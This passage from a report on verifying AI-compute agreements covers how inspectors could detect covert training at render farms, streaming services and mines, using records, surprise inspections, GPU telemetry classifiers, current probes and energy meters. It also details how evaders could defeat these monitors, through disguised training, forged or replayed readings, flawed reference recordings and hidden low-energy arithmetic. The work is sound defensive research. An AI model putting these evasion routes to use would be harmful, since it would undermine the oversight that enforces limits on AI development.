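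An owner who doesn't need the cards could let inspectors switch them off. The MIRI draft requires this when no other check is good enough, with inspectors or approved devices confirming that the hardware stays off. The farm's unexplained hours equal 583 cards sitting idle all month. If inspectors sealed 500 cards, the owner would no longer have to prove anything about those. This would suit a farm between films, but not a game-streaming service that needs every card each evening.

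Baker and colleagues propose that if doubts remain, inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, then ask for more intrusive access, and in an extreme case demand that the cards stay off during the investigation. A gap of 420,000 hours would justify the first two steps, but it would not by itself be evidence of a violation.

### What a state can fabricate

These checks depend on outsiders' records being independent of the owner. A firm can invent a client, but it can't make the bank show a payment or the tax office show the client's accounts. A government can do both, and it can also have a state-owned studio confirm false contracts and a power company issue a lower bill. It can even commission real films as cover, much as the Soviet Union made real medicines at Biopreparat.

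Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of a state's activities, such as its investment in computing or power supply, but can't reliably reveal the details of what it computes. For example, a rival government could notice a new substation beside a studio without learning whether the studio's GPUs are rendering graphics or training AI models.

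Comparing official figures with each other sometimes helps. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that economists have used mismatches between China's reported growth and its energy use to suggest that the growth was exaggerated. This works only if a government has failed to adjust one of the figures. Wasil and colleagues also expect evaders to disguise a data centre's energy use, for instance by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

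Records held abroad are much harder for a state to change than records held at home. The exporting country knows how many cards it sold, and the United States already checks on some military exports before and after delivery under its Blue Lantern programme. A render farm's foreign clients have their own copies of the rendered frames they paid for, and no single government controls a cryptocurrency's public ledger. If all of a render farm's clients are companies in the country under suspicion, inspectors should give little weight to what those clients say.

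Reruns are also hard to fake, because inspectors check the computation itself instead of relying on anyone's honesty. A state could still render the frames on other cards and present them as the farm's work, but it would need a second set of cards that inspectors don't know about. It could more easily have used those cards to train AI models.

### Surprise visits and people who talk

An owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. The MIRI draft therefore provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours. Its model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request an inspection of any facility in another member's territory.

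In a day, an operator could stop a training run and wipe the disks, but would barely have time to remove a fast network from more than a hundred machines. Officials may also search people and vehicles that leave the site during that time. American and Soviet inspectors did something similar under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They watched former missile factories from outside and could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

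Challenge inspections would be scarce. The draft allows 20 a year in each country, close to the 18 a year that Rahman cites for American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear sites, while Shunwang alone has more than 350 machine rooms. The draft's executive council would also have to agree to each visit. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

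Declared sites would get closer attention, because the draft requires continuous checks at every cluster above its limit. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, but that would be excessive for a render farm with 100 cards. The IAEA relies partly on equipment, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals to help monitor more than 700 facilities. Cameras and seals at a render farm could show whether anyone had added cards or changed the cables since the last visit, and would cost much less than a resident inspector.

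Interviewing employees can reveal things that inspecting equipment can't. Baker and colleagues expect colluding employees to struggle to keep a false story consistent. An inspector could ask the accountant, the network technician and an artist separately how busy the farm was in a particular week. To let employees report violations, Baker and colleagues suggest regular private visits to an office that the inspectors control. Everyone in a relevant job would go, and all visits would be the same length, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

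Rewarding informants may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the American brokerage Merrill Lynch.

These methods work best when many people know the secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, but a much smaller training run on 1,000 gaming cards might need only a handful of people. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people involved in AI development. An evader who spread the cards over dozens of sites would need more helpers and face a greater risk of exposure.

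Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, and challenge inspections as moderately effective against both. A government can threaten an informant's family or choose only loyal staff. The MIRI draft tries to counter this by offering informants asylum and treating retaliation as a violation. Scher and colleagues say the IAEA's rules lack these protections.

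### Each use against the checks

The table shows what an inspector should expect from an honest operator, with a large training run in the last row for comparison. Each row describes a site that does only one thing. A mixed site can match a lawful row for part of the day and the training row for the rest, so inspectors should compare the results of the checks hour by hour where they can.

| Use | Network between machines | Traffic leaving the site | Daily rhythm | Records that outsiders hold |
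| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film rendering | Modest links to storage; fast links only for split scenes | Finished frames, in batches | Follows deadlines, often runs all night | Clients' frames and payments, film credits |
| Scientific simulation | Little for small jobs, fast for very large ones | Occasional result files | Steady while jobs are queued | Grants, papers, volunteer-project scores |
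| Game streaming | Little | 10 to 30 megabits per second for each player | Evening peak, quiet mornings | Players, game publishers, internet providers |
| Internet cafe with its own cards | Ordinary local network | 100 to 200 kilobits per second for each player | Follows customers | Customers, game publishers |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Almost none | Short messages to a pool | Constant | Public ledger, mining pools |
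| Cards in storage | None | None | None | Sellers and shippers |
| Large training run | Fast links, or bursts over slow ones | Very little, unless several sites share the run | Constant, or whenever other work stops | Equipment suppliers; otherwise very few |

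## Telling workloads apart from the card's own readings

A farm's records account for many of its hours, but often not the ones that most need checking. The cards could fill part of this gap, because they constantly measure their own power, temperature and memory use. An inspector who collected these readings (telemetry) would know how heavily each card had been used since the last visit. Several research groups have tested whether the readings also reveal the kind of work. The most relevant paper is *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), by Robi Rahman of MIRI and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia. It covers gaming cards, and its workloads include rendering and mining as well as AI.

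### What a card reports

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA's management software provides: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCI Express. NVIDIA cards have provided these readings for several generations, and collecting them once a second doesn't measurably slow the card. One of NVIDIA's debugging tools gives far more detail but makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long. The nine readings contain no film frames or training text, so a studio has less reason to withhold them than to withhold its files.

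An idle card is easy to tell from a busy one. An idle RTX 5080 in the study drew 22 watts, while a card training a large model typically draws hundreds. Trustworthy readings would therefore show whether a streaming site's cards were really idle in the morning. Two jobs that both keep the card busy are harder to tell apart.

### Earlier classifiers

Some early research was about criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) counted 28 kinds of event on two laptops, such as the processor failing to find data in its fast memory. It compared mining 11 currencies with 11 other tasks, including 3D rendering, video encoding and a game. Five seconds of readings were enough to recognize mining almost perfectly, but a profile from one model of processor was useless on another.

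Those counts came from central processors. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) reports that Pott and colleagues later found such counts insufficient for detecting mining on a GPU. When they added the GPU's own readings, they detected 99.86% of it. Tanana tried a simpler set of rules on one gaming card. Mining kept the card about 92% busy with little variation, while the load from Blender and the game *Elden Ring* rose and fell. The rules caught eight of ten mining set-ups and wrongly flagged one of five lawful programs, a benchmark whose load was as steady as a miner's. These samples are too small to give a reliable error rate.

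Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* that GPU readings contain much finer detail. They recorded 3,430 jobs on a university cluster and tried to identify which of 26 types of neural network each job was training. Their best method was right 93% of the time with a minute of readings from the middle of a job, but only about 83% with the first minute. They suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading data. Every job was AI training, so the results don't show whether the same readings can separate training from rendering or mining.

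Motta (2026) compared AI with mining on gaming cards (the RTX 3050, 4070 and 5070), using small programs that ran beside the main job and timed their own operations. A classifier used these timings to separate mining from four families of AI model with a score above 0.90, where 1 is perfect, but Motta had to retrain it for each card.

### The 2026 test

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models. Three were gaming models: the RTX 5090, the RTX 5080 and the laptop version of the RTX 4050. The other six were AI accelerators, in machines with up to eight GPUs. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, or five minutes each on average.

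| Kind of work | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary AI training | 446 |
| Disguised AI training | 421 |
| AI inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering or video processing | 36 |
| Idle cards | 34 |
| Other non-AI work | 14 |

They cut the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and described each window with 166 numbers, such as the average power, how much it varied, and how closely the signal resembled itself a few seconds later. In the main test, they kept all the windows from a run together, so they never tested the classifier on a run used to train it. Otherwise, it could have scored well just by recognizing familiar runs.

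### Why training leaves a rhythm

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into a forward pass (running the model), a backward pass (working out the corrections) and an update (applying them). Inference has only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The update does little arithmetic but reads and writes a lot of memory, so the card's power draw dips briefly. This cycle repeats throughout training.

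Readings taken once a second can follow the training cycle only if each step lasts more than about two seconds. Shorter steps blur together, so a classifier has to rely on slower patterns, such as how memory use changes or how steady the power draw is. Rendering can also produce a repeating pattern, because the card goes through much the same stages for every frame.

No single measurement separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference set-ups on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them, this ratio fell within the range typical of training. Their classifier therefore uses changes in the readings over time.

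They also argue that evaders can move the work of training around but can't avoid the energy it uses, since training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. This helps an inspector who knows how much text the operator's models actually processed. Without that figure, heavy energy use could equally come from a lot of inference.

### How the classifier decides

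The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the 166 numbers, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount. The trees are trained on different random samples of the data, so they make different mistakes, and combining their outputs gives an estimated probability.

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari recommend two forests in sequence. The first uses all the numbers to classify the work as AI or not. If the result is AI, the second classifies the work as training or inference. The second forest uses how power, memory use and clock speed vary but not their absolute levels, which would mostly identify the card. A render job therefore sets off a false alarm only if the first forest classifies it as AI and the second classifies it as training. The AI denoisers that most Cycles jobs use might make the first error more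 likely.

### Accuracy on gaming cards

Across all nine GPU models, the classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. About 97% of its flags were right, but only because training made up more than 60% of the runs. If only 1% of windows were training, most flags would be wrong.

The next table gives the classifier's accuracy for each gaming card. For the middle column, the classifier was trained on some runs from a card and tested on other runs from the same card. For the last column, it was trained only on runs from the other eight card models.

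| Card | Learned from the same card | Learned from the other eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 4050 (laptop) | 95.1% | 100% |
| RTX 5080 | 99.9% | 100% |
| RTX 5090 | 97.6% | 100% |
| The six AI accelerators | 99.4% or more | 99.4% or more |

The classifier did better on an RTX 5090 when it was trained on eight other GPU models than when it was trained on the 5090 alone, probably because the eight supplied many more examples, likely including the same programs. The 100% accuracy therefore shows that the method works on a new card, but is weaker evidence that it works on new software. When Rahman and Tajdari held back one undisguised program at a time from training, accuracy averaged 97.6%, which is probably the better guide for an inspector who meets an unfamiliar renderer.

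Classifiers trained on only one model of card did much worse. Those trained on a single gaming model were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre cards, and they also did poorly on other gaming cards. Rahman and Tajdari consider this irrelevant to governance because a regulator can collect readings from many models. That is reasonable, but it means inspectors need a varied set of readings before they start, and three gaming models are a small beginning.

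### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade the classifier, developing 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retraining it after each round. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case of it. It detected 95% of unfamiliar disguises on average when the evader had no inside knowledge. In the hardest cases, where the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, it detected between 43% and 87% of unfamiliar disguises. Inspectors would therefore have good reason to keep their classifier secret and update it often.

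Even a 43% detection rate could be enough to identify training over a long run. If the rate applies window by window, a card that trained all day would have 43% of its windows flagged, against about 3% for a lawful card. An evader could lower that share by training for less of the day, but would need more time or more cards.

Disguises that spread the work over several GPUs were the easiest to detect, with at least 99.6% caught. Those tests used machines full of AI accelerators, and the study never ran more than two RTX 5090s together. Such work might be even easier to detect on gaming cards, because they exchange data over PCI Express, and PCI Express traffic is one of the nine readings.

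### 88,000 false alarms a day

A false-positive rate of 3% sounds low until it applies to a whole farm. Suppose 1,000 cards do only lawful work, and inspectors check every card in separate 30-second windows, day and night:

1,000 cards × 2,880 windows a day = 2,880,000 windows

2,880,000 × 3.06% ≈ 88,000 false flags a day

Nobody could investigate that many, so inspectors would have to pool the results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external current probe on one H200 and raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. How much such a rule helps depends on whether errors are scattered or clustered. The table compares the two extremes for the 1,000 cards. In the last column, the classifier always misreads certain long jobs and never misreads the others.

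| Rule for raising an alarm | Alarms a day if errors are scattered at random | Alarms a day if errors come from certain jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any flagged window | 88,000 | 88,000 |
| Three or more flagged in a block of five | about 160 | about 17,600 |
| At least half flagged in an hour | practically none | about 730 |

Classification errors seem to cluster. A job repeats the same operations for minutes or hours, so if one window resembles training, the next probably does too. Rahman and Tajdari tested windows from 5 to 120 seconds long, and accuracy stayed between about 98 and 99%. If the errors were momentary noise, the longer windows should have removed most of them. Some errors may also cluster at the start of jobs. In Kimpson's recordings of one kind of inference, five of 850 windows were wrongly flagged, and all five were the first in their runs. Tang and colleagues had the same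 trouble with the first minute. A farm that runs thousands of short jobs would have many starts at which these errors could occur.

When false alarms cluster, an alarm rule is less effective, but the alarms are easier to investigate. A farm's cards often work on the same film with the same software, so one misclassified job could account for thousands of flags. If the farm runs 100 large jobs a day and the classifier gets 3% of them wrong, inspectors have about three jobs a day to investigate. They can rerun part of each one and, if it is rendering, add its readings to the classifier's lawful examples. The same kind of job should then cause fewer alarms.

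Comparing cards at the same moment also helps. If errors were independent, about 31 of the 1,000 cards would be wrongly flagged in any window, and almost never more than 60. A training run on 100 cards would stand out at once. A film render misread as training would also stand out, but the inspector could check it against the job log.

The remaining errors matter more when the compute limit is lower. Wrongly flagging 3.06% of the time amounts to 734 card-hours a day at this farm. At the Tsinghua group's rate, that is enough to complete a run of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so an inspector who saw only the total couldn't rule out a run that needs approval under the MIRI draft. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft bans, would take nearly five years. Telemetry with this error rate could therefore help enforce the ban, but it couldn't enforce the approval rule by itself.

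### Lawful users who really do train

Some correct flags will not indicate a violation. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detects whether a GPU is training a model, but not how large the model is or whether an agreement allows the training. Their examples of training include a small image classifier of the kind students build. An effects studio that trains a network to reconstruct a city, or a laboratory that trains a force field, should also be flagged. If the agreement permits small runs, inspectors will have to look into more than 3.06% of lawful work.

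An inspector could resolve many of these cases by adding up the flagged hours. A laboratory that trains a force field on eight cards for a week stays far below the level that needs approval, so the inspector could leave it alone unless its cards were contributing to a larger run elsewhere.

A different kind of classifier could narrow the search. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes one trained only on power readings from training runs of Llama language models. It rated training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, as similar to Llama's, and rated inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, as clearly different. BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. Such a filter might avoid flagging the studio with its city, but the experiment used a single GPU and a handful of models. The filter would also be of little use if the agreement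 covered large models that make pictures or video.

### What the test leaves open

The 3.06% rate combines AI inference with all the non-AI work, and about two-thirds of those runs were inference. Rahman and Tajdari give no separate rate for rendering, mining or science, so the rate at a real render farm could be much lower or much higher. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on the 36 rendering and video runs, a true error rate of up to about 8% would still be plausible. The 26,496 windows make the study look larger than it is, because they come from only 1,396 runs.

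Games are the biggest gap in the evidence. The study names no games among its workloads, nor any fleet of cards that streams games to thousands of players. The mining studies by Gangwal and colleagues and Tanana included a few games, and their methods didn't misclassify any as mining, but they didn't compare games with AI training. A card streaming a game also encodes video, generates pixels with neural networks and may train a tiny network while the game runs. Inspectors would need recordings from a real streaming service before they could rely on telemetry to identify this workload.

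The gaming cards in the study were also recent. It included no AMD cards and no RTX 3090s, the most likely training cards in an old Ethereum mine. It also didn't test training across several machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect that to be easy to recognize because the machines have to communicate so much. This is plausible for ordinary training, but methods that exchange data only occasionally would give the classifier less evidence.

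### Whether inspectors can believe the readings

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. The operator's computer collects them, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that its software could fabricate readings or replay ones recorded during permitted work while the card trains a model. Improving the classifier would not help, because it would be analysing false data. In *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a Manifund funding proposal for follow-up work, Rahman acknowledges that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software and in any operating system could let an evader insert false readings.

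The assumption is much safer when the person under suspicion doesn't control the computer. A company that rents out cards could use telemetry to check its customers, as long as it keeps control of the underlying system. This check would suit an honest render farm or a network like Shunwang's, which may not know what its customers run, but it wouldn't help if the company itself were cheating.

Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring an owner would require hardware to protect the readings in three places. The card would need a way to report its measurements that the owner's software can't alter, and it would have to sign them with a secret key in a way that exposes old recordings. The monitoring program would also need protection so that the owner couldn't replace it with one that approves everything. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, notes that current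 GPUs provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and proposes timing and memory measurements that don't rely on the maker's counters. These can indicate that a card is active even if its owner has tampered with it, but they are statistical signs rather than proof. Protections built into future cards would not secure readings from the RTX 5090s already in warehouses.

Inspectors can make forgery harder by comparing the card's readings with a measurement the owner doesn't control. Rahman and Tajdari connected their RTX 5080 computer to a cheap smart plug and recorded 49 workloads. For ordinary work, each extra watt the card reported corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Some disguises also made the computer's main processor work hard. The card's readings didn't capture this, but the plug's showed that the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to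 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work. Forged readings would have to match the measurements from such a meter as well as the job log and the results of any rerun. In a follow-up project, Rahman plans to use sensors that are independent of the computer, on a machine with six RTX 3090s.

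## Measuring electricity from outside the card

An owner can falsify what a card's software reports, but every calculation also draws current through the card's power cable, and inspectors can measure that current with their own instruments. Engineers call such a physical trace of computation a side channel. Between September and November 2026, researchers published four studies of this side channel, none of which measured a gaming card. The studies examined what kinds of work inspectors could identify, whether they could detect undeclared work, and how much computation an owner could hide within a given amount of electricity use.

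### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the changing magnetic field around a wire, to the cable that powers an H200. The coil responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure how many watts the card draws, but it can detect changes that last less than a millionth of a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces. The traces covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, in use and in three kinds of training, as well as 25 kinds of non-AI work.

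Their classifier has the same two stages as Rahman and Tajdari's but uses 30 measurements of each trace, mostly of how the signal divides between slow and fast fluctuations. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

The main sign of training is a brief dip in power at each model update, which the probe can detect even when training steps are short.

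Inspectors could probably use cheaper equipment than the researchers did. The researchers sampled the current ten million times a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when they reduced the recordings to 38,000 readings a second. But some owners may object to any probe, because attackers have used physical side channels to recover the designs and weights of neural networks.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, and these disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the hardest one 48 to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once they added a rule specifically to detect the dip.

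### No renderer, game or miner

The 25 kinds of non-AI work were an idle card and 24 small test programs, each of which repeats one basic operation, such as sorting numbers, multiplying matrices or copying memory. None was a renderer, a game or a cryptocurrency miner. A renderer mixes many such operations and often finishes a frame with an AI denoiser, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake film rendering for AI training.

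The AI inference was also narrow, since the models only processed prompts and never generated text. Kimpson later applied two versions of the classifier to recordings from another H200 experiment. One flagged every window of declared prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The two experiments sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain some of these errors. But an inspector at a render farm would also be applying the classifier to work its designers never recorded.

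The best outside measurements of gaming cards come from research on secret cryptocurrency mining. Xiao, Li and colleagues (*MagTracer*, 2023) attached a $3 magnetic sensor to the outside of a PC and tested 12 GeForce and two AMD Radeon models. They compared mining with 80 other tasks, including games, video encoding, physics simulation and neural network training. The sensor detected 98.6% of the mining on average and wrongly flagged less than 0.7% of the other work on each card.

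It works because a miner's guesses go through the card in large batches, and the current peaks with each batch. A GTX 1080 Ti makes about 33 million guesses a second and handles about 22,400 at a time:

33 million ÷ 22,400 ≈ 1,470 batches a second

Mining on that card therefore produces a magnetic hum at about 1.5 kilohertz. An inspector could leave a sensor on each machine in a declared mine and investigate whenever the hum stopped. The sensor detected 97.4% of mining even in a room with more than 30 servers.

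The sensor's classifier needs training recordings from each model of card. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on the GTX 1080 Ti alone, it caught 83.3% of mining on the other 13 models, but only 49% on the RTX 3070. The sensor may also fail to detect mining of Pearl, the coin that most large GPU mines would now choose. The hum disappeared when the researchers removed the heavy memory reading from Ethereum's mining function, and Pearl mining multiplies matrices instead.

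### Looking for undeclared work

A classifier has to learn to recognize training, including training disguised in ways that nobody has invented yet. Scher and Thiergart proposed a signature check that avoids this problem. Inspectors record the declared work on the operator's own cards and later flag anything that looks different.

Kimpson tested this on 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text, all with one small language model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson used a one-class model, which learns only from examples of declared work. It consists of 500 decision trees that split the recorded five-second windows at random. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate from the others, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson then used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold at the score that 5%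 of their windows exceeded.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including every kind of disguised training in the study, although it was built without any examples of training. Kimpson also hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in a day of declared inference. Running continuously with Kimpson's three-in-five alarm rule, the model detected all 188, typically within three seconds.

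It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 1,000 cards would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. The estimate is also uncertain, because the card was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. For a card generating text, the data are compatible with anything from zero to about six false alarms an hour.

Inspectors could deal with many brief alarms by checking how long each one lasts. The monitor was in alarm less than 0.1% of the time during declared work, whereas a training run big enough to matter would cause alarms lasting hours.

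### When the recordings are wrong

The check depends on two sets of reference recordings, one to train the model and one to set the threshold. Kimpson tried several faulty references.

| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | All 188 bursts found | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Idle cards missing from both parts | Flagged, but lost among constant alarms | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
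| Idle cards only in the recordings that set the threshold | All 188 bursts missed | No alarms |
| Training in 5% of the recordings that set the threshold | Hardest disguise missed completely | Fewer windows flagged than before |

The constant alarms in the second row are a nuisance, but inspectors can at least see from them that something is wrong. The last two rows are worse because no alarm sounds. In both, the recordings used to set the threshold include work that the model has not learned. That work scores high, which raises the threshold so far that hidden training scores below it.

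Kimpson recommends that inspectors test the monitor by running known training on the card. This test exposed the fault in the third row's monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of the training. The monitor in the last row flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run, so the test needs examples that are as hard to spot as whatever an evader might run. Inspectors should also watch the cards while they make the reference, to ensure that nobody is training on them.

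One visit isn't enough, because references that Kimpson made from a few minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

### Farms whose jobs change every day

When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The alarms were correct because the work was undeclared, but such alarms are a serious problem for lawful owners of gaming cards. If a render farm's declaration relied on recordings made while rendering last month's film, the monitor might be in alarm throughout the rendering of the next one. Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections, which calls for an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

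A render farm would need only a few recordings for each renderer if, for example, all scenes rendered in Blender have similar signatures. If the signature changes with each scene, the farm would need a new recording for almost every job. Nobody has measured how much signatures vary between scenes, but Kimpson's results are not encouraging. Reading prompts and generating text are two phases of running the same language model, yet when the reference recordings left out prompt reading, the test flagged all of it.

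A game-streaming service has the same problem on a larger scale. Kimpson used about 43 minutes of text generation for the reference, and at that rate GeForce NOW's 4,500 or so games would take roughly 3,200 card-hours. A hundred cards could finish in a day and a half, but somebody would have to play every game, and play it again after each major update.

A long list of declared work might also make the check less sensitive. The model's scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.68 for declared work and from 0.66 to 0.71 for training and undeclared non-AI work, so they overlapped slightly even with three simple activities. Adding thousands of scenes and games to the list would probably make some training look like declared work.

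The check works much better on a cryptocurrency mine, which runs one program day and night. A Pearl mine may be an exception, because its matrix multiplication could resemble training.

At a render farm, inspectors could compare jobs afterwards instead of recording them all beforehand. The probes would run continuously, and whenever inspectors reran a logged frame, they would check whether the current it drew matched the probe's original measurement. At Kimpson's sampling rate, the raw signal would take up about 35 GB per card per day. The 25 numbers that Kimpson's model uses for each window would take up less than 2 MB and would probably also reveal less about the film.

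### How much computation a meter can miss

Inspectors might not need to identify what the GPUs are computing if electricity measurements could rule out a forbidden run. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation could go undetected by an electricity meter.

The energy used per operation varies widely. On one A100 tested, it ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers with unfavourable values. A meter shows only the total energy used, so a few energy-intensive operations can look the same as many operations that each use little energy.

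They measure the uncertainty with a ratio called β. It is the largest amount of hidden computation that fits the meter reading, divided by what the machine could have done in that time at full speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, an operator could be hiding a tenth of the machine's capacity. Both energy and time limit the hidden work, and β is the smaller of the two limits:

energy limit = h × (r₁ − r₂) ÷ r₃ + b

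time limit = (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. r₁ and r₂ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r₃ is the lowest plausible energy per hidden operation. b covers uncertainty about the power a card draws without computing, and g is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs.

If the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work 8-bit numbers, r₁ is 2.19 picojoules, r₂ is 1.10, r₃ is 0.51, b is 0.26 and g is 2. The worst case for the inspector comes when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity:

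energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The meter could miss more computation than the whole machine could do in the declared format, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

The figure of 1.16 rests on the assumption that every quantity takes the value that most helps the evader at once, which may be impossible in practice. Kimpson and colleagues also built a real example. They compared an honest run with one that used less energy for the same declared work and put the saved energy into hidden operations. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity without exceeding the energy an honest run could have used. The true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

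Inspectors can reduce β if they know more. The last two columns show how quickly hidden work at a farm of 1,000 RTX 5090s could reach two limits in the MIRI draft. These times are based on the assumptions that A100 results carry over to gaming cards, which nobody has tested, and that hidden training proceeds at the Tsinghua group's rate.

| What inspectors know or assume, added step by step | β | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
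| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | half a day | 7 weeks |
| Its energy use, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | under 2 days | over 5 months |
| Hidden work costs as much energy as real language-model arithmetic | 0.071 | 8 days | 2 years |
| The cards stayed warm throughout | 0.059 | 9 days | 2½ years |

On its own, rerunning the declared work lowers β only to 0.34, not 0.059, and only if inspectors know the clock speed at which the original work ran. They have no practical way to observe that speed yet, and without it β stays near 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the inspectors' hardware uses almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. Even if β were 0.059, the meter could help enforce the draft's ban but not its approval rule.

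All these figures hold only if the declared work really happened. At a render farm, inspectors would have to establish that from the frames and clients. Rendering may also leave more uncertainty than the 16-bit arithmetic in the study, because it relies heavily on 32-bit numbers. If an inspector's estimate of the energy needed for a film were off by a few per cent, the difference could power a lot of 8-bit arithmetic, which uses little energy per operation.

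### Checking that cards are idle

Electricity is much better evidence when the owner says the cards did nothing. Then h is zero, and b is the only uncertainty left in the energy limit. That gives a β of 0.26 if the hidden work uses the least energy possible for arithmetic, and only about 0.05 if it uses as much energy as real language-model arithmetic.

The remaining uncertainty arises because idle cards don't all draw the same power. The idle A100 drew 63 watts when cold and up to 96 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for the meter's error widened this range to 41 watts.

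Suppose a farm says that its 1,000 RTX 5090s are idle. If each idles at about 22 watts, like the RTX 5080 in Rahman and Tajdari's study, they draw 22 kilowatts in total. Training at full power, they would draw 575 kilowatts, which any meter would show. Training on only a few of the cards is harder to rule out. If idle power is as uncertain as on the A100, the leeway is 41 kilowatts, enough to run about 75 cards at full power. At the Tsinghua group's rate, those cards would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

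Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by measuring idle power directly. On the A100, that would leave an uncertainty of about 8.5 watts per card, which across the farm adds up to enough power to run about 15 cards. Those 15 cards would need over five weeks to reach 10²² FLOP. An evader could get more computation from the same electricity by running cards below full power, so the actual times could be somewhat shorter than these estimates.

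Meters work best if idle and busy cards are on separate circuits. A streaming site with 1,500 morning players on 5,000 cards could group the players on the same racks, so that the meters for the other racks should show only idle power. If it spread the players across the building, every meter would measure a mixture of busy and idle cards, which would be harder for inspectors to interpret.

A Rogowski coil can't replace the meter in this test because it doesn't measure steady current, but it would detect a card that started training. Results for idle cards can vary from day to day, though. Kimpson's model flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next.

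### Training's pulse in a building's electricity

Putting probes on every card would take a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole data centre could detect training. When many cards train a model together, power use falls by about 30% each time they pause to exchange corrections, about once a second.

The rhythm drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest card, so a test for a pulse at one fixed rate often fails. Kimpson and colleagues divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measure how strongly the power pulses at each rate between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. They then use the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the best path through a series of states, to search for a strong pulse whose rate changes only gradually.

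In simulations, this method detected 96 to 100% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%.

The most effective disguise they found hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, they still detected 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small experiment, the disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same quality.

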